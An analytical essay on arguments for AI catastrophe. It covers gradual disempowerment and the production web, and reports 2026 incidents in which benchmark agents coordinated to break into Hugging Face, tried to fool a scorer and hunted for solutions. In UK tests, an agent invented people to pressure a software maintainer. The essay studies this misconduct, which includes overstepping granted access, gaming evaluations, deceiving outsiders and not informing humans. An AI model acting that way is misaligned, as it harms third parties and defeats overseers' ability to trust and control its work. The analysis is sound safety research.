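The reply is that noticing a problem isn't enough when whoever stops alone falls behind. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight would lose business, and that countries which gave up the economic benefits of AI would lose influence to those that didn't. Governments have similarly had good scientific advice on climate change for decades without acting on it fast enough. An AI adviser might honestly tell a minister that automating the army would weaken democracy, but that refusing would leave the country open to attack.

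This reply works best between rival states. Within one country, a law can bind every company at once, so no company has to fall behind by obeying it. Loyal AI might also help rivals negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests, and better tools for collective bargaining. But AI good enough to do this may arrive no sooner than AI good enough to replace most workers.

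People might also wait too long to reverse the change. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people who had delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees would have no other options, and that the system could stop them from going back. But this would happen only if the AI employees were willing to resist. A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argues that corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it, would solve the problem. Corrigibility would make the change easier to reverse, but people would still have to agree to bear the cost of reversing it.

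*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation alone doesn't permanently disempower people. They may still be able to take decisions back, replace the systems or reform the institutions that use them. An argument for catastrophe has to show how people would lose all of these options. Kulveit and colleagues show this most convincingly for an automated army and police force, which could make protest useless. They explain less convincingly why people would give up control of both before seeing the danger.

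### Opposition and evidence

*Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios on sociological grounds. It argues that they treat technology as if it largely drove itself and include only feedback loops that make things worse, whereas real societies also push back through organised opposition. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened, so workers might revolt against AI long before it took their jobs. Jedlička thinks the biggest upheavals could come from people's expectations of advanced AI.

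The criticism is partly unfair. Christiano includes popular movements for reform and countries that try to slow down, while Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and regulation. But these stories mostly assume that the opposition loses, and Jedlička is right that its chances need more attention. Workers have the most bargaining power early on, while the economy still needs them. However, conflict can speed up a dangerous technology. One of Jedlička's examples is the Manhattan Project, whose success encouraged governments to spend heavily on military science.

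The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mainly historical. Labour's share of the American economy has stayed near 60% for over a century, so earlier machines didn't push workers out of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could also take over the new jobs that automation creates. In their simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that model is right, rising wages in the next few years won't be much evidence either way. Other measures they propose would be more informative, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

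The best historical evidence offered for this argument comes from rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes and tend to be less answerable to the public. However, Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a government's dependence on its citizens matters, but it also suggests that strong institutions can survive with less of that dependence.

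### When people supply the agency

Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) tries to justify concern about AI without assuming that it has agency or goals. Flint observes that every powerful system so far has had people among its parts. A court can't issue a summons without staff, and Google's search engine would eventually stop if nobody maintained its data centres. AI may make it possible to build powerful systems that run without people.

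Engineers can improve machines by tinkering with them, but they can't yet do the same with human minds. They could therefore improve every part of a system without people, and its power would grow over years or decades. Whoever used it would gain power too, at least for a time. Flint argues that existential risk has increased along with human power over the past ten thousand years, so another rapid gain should worry us.

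Greater power also helped people eradicate smallpox, and Flint accepts that some gains in power have made humanity safer. His argument is a good reason to pay attention to AI, but it doesn't describe how a catastrophe would happen.

One possible route to losing control is for people to supply the planning that a capable tool lacks. If software were extremely good at hacking and persuasion but never formed a strategy, an intelligence service could choose its targets, decide when it should hide, and protect it from discovery. People similarly planned the Stuxnet attack on Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the malware carried out the sabotage. Stuxnet damaged one kind of equipment at one type of site, whereas a more general tool could be useful at every stage of a coup.

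The intelligence service and its software would together have all of Carlsmith's APS properties, so this argument moves agency from the AI to its users. That still affects prevention, because police can investigate people, who have to communicate and spend money, and one person can direct only so many systems. The danger could also arrive sooner, because developers wouldn't first have to build an AI that plans. A successful plot would be terrible for everyone else, but some humans would still control the future. It would lead to the loss of human control that the other arguments describe only if the plotters killed everyone or lost control of their own software.

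### Has the agency only moved?

The economic stories also involve agency. Ruthenis's *Reframing the AI Risk* calls the human economy the main "vehicle of agency" in Christiano's story. But if agency means choosing actions because of their predicted effects, the economy as a whole is not an agent, because competition doesn't predict anything. Companies that grow faster come to make up more of the economy, as in natural selection.

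Critch also prefers not to call such processes agents. He says we could explain the fall of humanity by the combined behaviour of many agents or by the competitive pressure on them, much as we can describe the human body through chemistry or biology. The two explanations suggest different things to change.

The managers, ministers and customers in these stories are agents, though, and the AI systems that replace them probably would be too. A system that runs a construction company has to anticipate late deliveries and plan around them. Like the hard version, the stories describe mindless selection towards a wrong target, and they don't require an AI that plans to take power from humanity. But the selection acts on companies full of agents and is powerful because those agents are intelligent, so the stories don't show that optimisation would be enough by itself.

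### Assumptions about AI and assumptions about society

These arguments differ from Bensinger's random-plan argument in where they place the difficult assumptions.

| Argument | What the AI must do | What must go wrong in society |
|---|---|---|
| Random plan | Find a way to achieve a superhumanly hard goal | Somebody carries out the plan |
| Getting what we measure | Beat people at reaching measurable goals | People fail to correct the measures in time |
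| Production web | Run companies faster and more cheaply than people | Companies and governments fail to agree on limits |
| Gradual disempowerment | Replace people in most kinds of work | Institutions stop serving people, who can't reverse the change |
| Planning by human users | Do some powerful tasks extremely well | A small group escapes legal control |

The random-plan argument assumes an extraordinarily powerful search, but one person pressing a button could be enough to do the damage. In the economic arguments, AI that was only as good as a competent manager might do the damage if it were much cheaper, but only after a long series of failures by companies, courts and governments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly treats gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many agents' actions, and leaves open how competent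 the AI is.

The hard and soft versions of AI risk are therefore separate arguments rather than two ends of a single scale. Someone who expects AI to level off near human ability can reject the random-plan argument and still fear the production web. They would want to know whether rival companies and countries can keep an agreement to slow down. Someone with great confidence in democratic institutions can dismiss the production web but still worry about a lethal plan, and would want to know what proportion of very powerful plans are lethal.

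## What AI agents did in 2026: the Hugging Face break-in and related tests

Much of the evidence so far has come from games, small models and history, but in July 2026 several hundred AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, which was running the agents, calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking somebody without authorisation.

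The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to reach a secret string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at hacking, so it had switched off the filters that normally block it. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, pieced together what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. On 8 July some agents found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 used the resulting message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly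 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied private code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

### What the agents were after

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

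Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that a scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent most of the following days trying to find out how this scorer worked and how to fool it, and hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems. In fact, OpenAI wasn't checking their records in that way, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flag.

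OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. It calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
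| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or log-in details in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check this sorting carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. In both cases, the agents wanted to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

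The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would mean manipulating a stranger, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Only three to six agents considered telling a human, and none did.

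The investigators had six days at OpenAI and couldn't question the research model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although it had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, which one commenter on the LessWrong copy called extremely restrictive. The findings about the attack's scale are fairly secure because they rest on a large archive of messages, but the findings about motives are less secure.

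### The UK's 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
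|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Most of the actions came from one agent's long effort, and later agents reused what it left behind, so these aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

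AISI's agents didn't need to break out because the institute had given them internet access. It had also switched off the developers' filters and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks can't fully explain the behaviour. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents believed that their targets were real.

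### Optimisation, agency or poor supervision?

A defender of the hard version can point to how the models learned this behaviour. In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a program it wasn't supposed to see. It found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded it for the result. OpenAI found that agents cheated and probed off-limits systems more often as training went on. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it didn't require any foresight from the training algorithm.

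The attack itself is much harder to explain without agency. A blind search tested against the real scoring would have found that handing in the flag was enough. The agents held back from doing so because they wrongly expected a scorer to catch them. We can't explain why they went to Hugging Face without referring to their beliefs and what they expected their actions to achieve. They also divided the work, and one of the main coordinators seems to have lost interest in the attack when it turned up nothing useful.

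However, these agents only partly fit Carlsmith's argument. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or log-in details in general are a fair example of instrumental convergence, since such access would help with many tasks. By the same argument, staying in existence should be just as useful, yet agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs so that others could learn from the result. One agreed to do this with a very large part of its budget left.

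Many of these volunteers thought they had already ruined their own chances, so they were giving up little. An agent that cares about the group's success also has a reason to sacrifice itself. The theory can allow for both points, but then it predicts less about what any particular agent will do. OpenAI's more specific explanation for the teamwork is that it had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and the habit spread to other settings.

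The agents also put up little resistance at the end. Many, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those noticed they had lost access and decided to wait for it to come back.

The third reading is that the agents' capabilities grew faster than OpenAI's supervision of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. In May, agents in training were already leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and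 resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the following evening.

Capability mattered, because the agents found flaws that nobody had known about. But their supervisors had seen some of the activity and could have ended the tests, so this isn't a clear case of superior intelligence outwitting them. OpenAI says its ordinary safeguards for customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In preliminary experiments, its standard instructions and software also made models at least a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure. If that result holds up, the tendency to break in was strong only in the conditions OpenAI had chosen for the test.

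The number of agents, the extent of the damage and the unsolvable tasks are among the most striking facts, but they don't favour any reading. A very hard task pushes a blind search towards strange solutions and gives a planner a reason to look more widely for a solution. It also keeps agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board.

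The false belief about the scorer is the best evidence for agency, and the rise in cheating during training is the best evidence that optimisation produced it. Together, these claims match Veedrac's picture of optimisation as the tiger and agents as its teeth, except that OpenAI had set out to build agents.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped. This is probably right, but it isn't reassuring, because Carlsmith and Omohundro also start from agents that only want to complete a task. Nothing in the July events suggests, however, that such agents would go on to seek lasting control over people.

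### Do capable models fail systematically?

Most of these arguments assume that a dangerous AI would keep pushing in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test whether models' mistakes are like that. The researchers, several of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

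error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. The paper defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from scatter:

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half averages 10. Its squared error is also 16, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. The first model is like an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and the second is the "hot mess".

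The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors were. This was true even among attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because hard questions take longer. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

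Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more coherent than small models, and sometimes less. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

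Averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to a sixteenth but leaves the bias unchanged. Once an agent has sent an email, however, it can't average that email with others it might have sent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, this counts against the soft versions that rely on a planning agent. It also counts against the hard version, since a process whose results scatter at random isn't optimising anything very strongly.

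### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM (2026) objects that the paper doesn't use "incoherence" in its ordinary sense. He adds that the results wouldn't justify conclusions about future alignment even if they had come out differently.

AISI's runs show why the first objection matters. Score a run 1 if the agent acted against outsiders and 0 if it didn't, so that 0 is the right answer. If p is the share of runs in which it happened, the error is p, the bias squared is p², and the variance is p − p². Then:

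incoherence = 1 − p

Mythos 5 did this in 9 runs out of 43, which gives an incoherence of 79%. Yet in the worst case the agent kept up its deception over many steps. A model that plotted skilfully against its developers in one run out of a thousand would score 99.9%. Incoherence measures how much a model's failures vary from one run to the next, so it can be high even when a failure, once begun, is purposeful.

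A commenter on RobertM's post asked how models could be growing less coherent when companies are racing to extend the length of the tasks they can complete. Both can happen at once because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while the total error falls. For example, if a model's squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and its variance falls from 4 to 2, its total error falls from 10 to 3, but its incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

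Two other posts question what the experiments show. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that something unrelated to the models being tested could also explain the results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the single number combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

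Hägele and colleagues qualify their findings because they believe their tasks rewarded the right thing. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias will come to dominate as models improve, because a better model will pursue the faulty target more accurately. OpenAI's training was partly such a case, since it had sometimes rewarded cheating.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the Hugging Face message board while the attack was growing joined in. This is weaker evidence of systematic behaviour than 533 independent attempts would be, because the agents were reading each other's messages. One agent's random error can become everyone's error if the others read about it and believe it. Averaging removes random errors only when they are independent, so it may not work for agents that talk to each other.

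### Amodei's moderate version

In January 2026, six months before these incidents, Dario Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* for a position between the pessimists and those who see no danger. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI systems seek power. He thinks its proponents mistake a loose argument about incentives for a proof and assume an AI with a single narrow goal. In his view, real models are psychologically more complicated, with a range of humanlike motives learned from their training text.

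Amodei defends a more moderate version of the worry, arguing that training is hard to control and gives models many kinds of strange behaviour. Some of that behaviour may be persistent and destructive, and in a highly capable agent it could be catastrophic. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on. This is a soft version that needs both agency and intelligence. It differs from Carlsmith's mainly in how it explains why the target is wrong. Almost any fault could be the cause, and it doesn't have to lead to power-seeking as a means to some other goal.

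Harlan Stewart of MIRI and other critics reply that the argument Amodei rejects is about systems far more capable than today's. A weak system might fail to seek power because it can't get any, or because it hasn't inferred that power would help. Its good behaviour therefore can't refute a claim about stronger systems.

This is logically correct, but evidence can count against a claim without refuting it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that power-seeking is inevitable in much stronger systems. They expect today's systems to behave well with a probability of 80% if it is inevitable, and 95% if it isn't. Seeing today's systems behave well should lower their 50% to about 46%. A critic who puts the probability of good behaviour at 95% in both cases learns nothing from good or bad behaviour, and so can't cite the Hugging Face break-in as support.

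The pessimists' claim would look doubtful if agents kept improving at long tasks while becoming less inclined to take access nobody had given them, even when it would help and they had no reason to think they were being tested. This evidence would count only if the agents were capable enough to see how power could help them, as those of July 2026 evidently were on a small scale. Pessimists could make their claim easier to test by stating in advance the level of capability at which they would be surprised by continued restraint.

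Amodei's position is harder to find evidence against, because he allows for many kinds of failure. It would look wrong if models from different companies, trained differently, all gathered power in much the same way, and did so more reliably as they became more capable. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic both overstepped their limits in July, which is weak evidence of such a pattern. However, both were taking hacking tests with their filters off, and Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in only about a fifth of its runs.

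OpenAI's training offers a more direct test. Its models probed off-limits systems more while the company was accidentally rewarding them for it, so the increase shows only that models learn to do what is rewarded. If the probing fades once OpenAI stops rewarding it, Amodei's view that power-seeking isn't inevitable will look better. If it still grows as the models improve, the pessimists will have a kind of evidence they have so far lacked.
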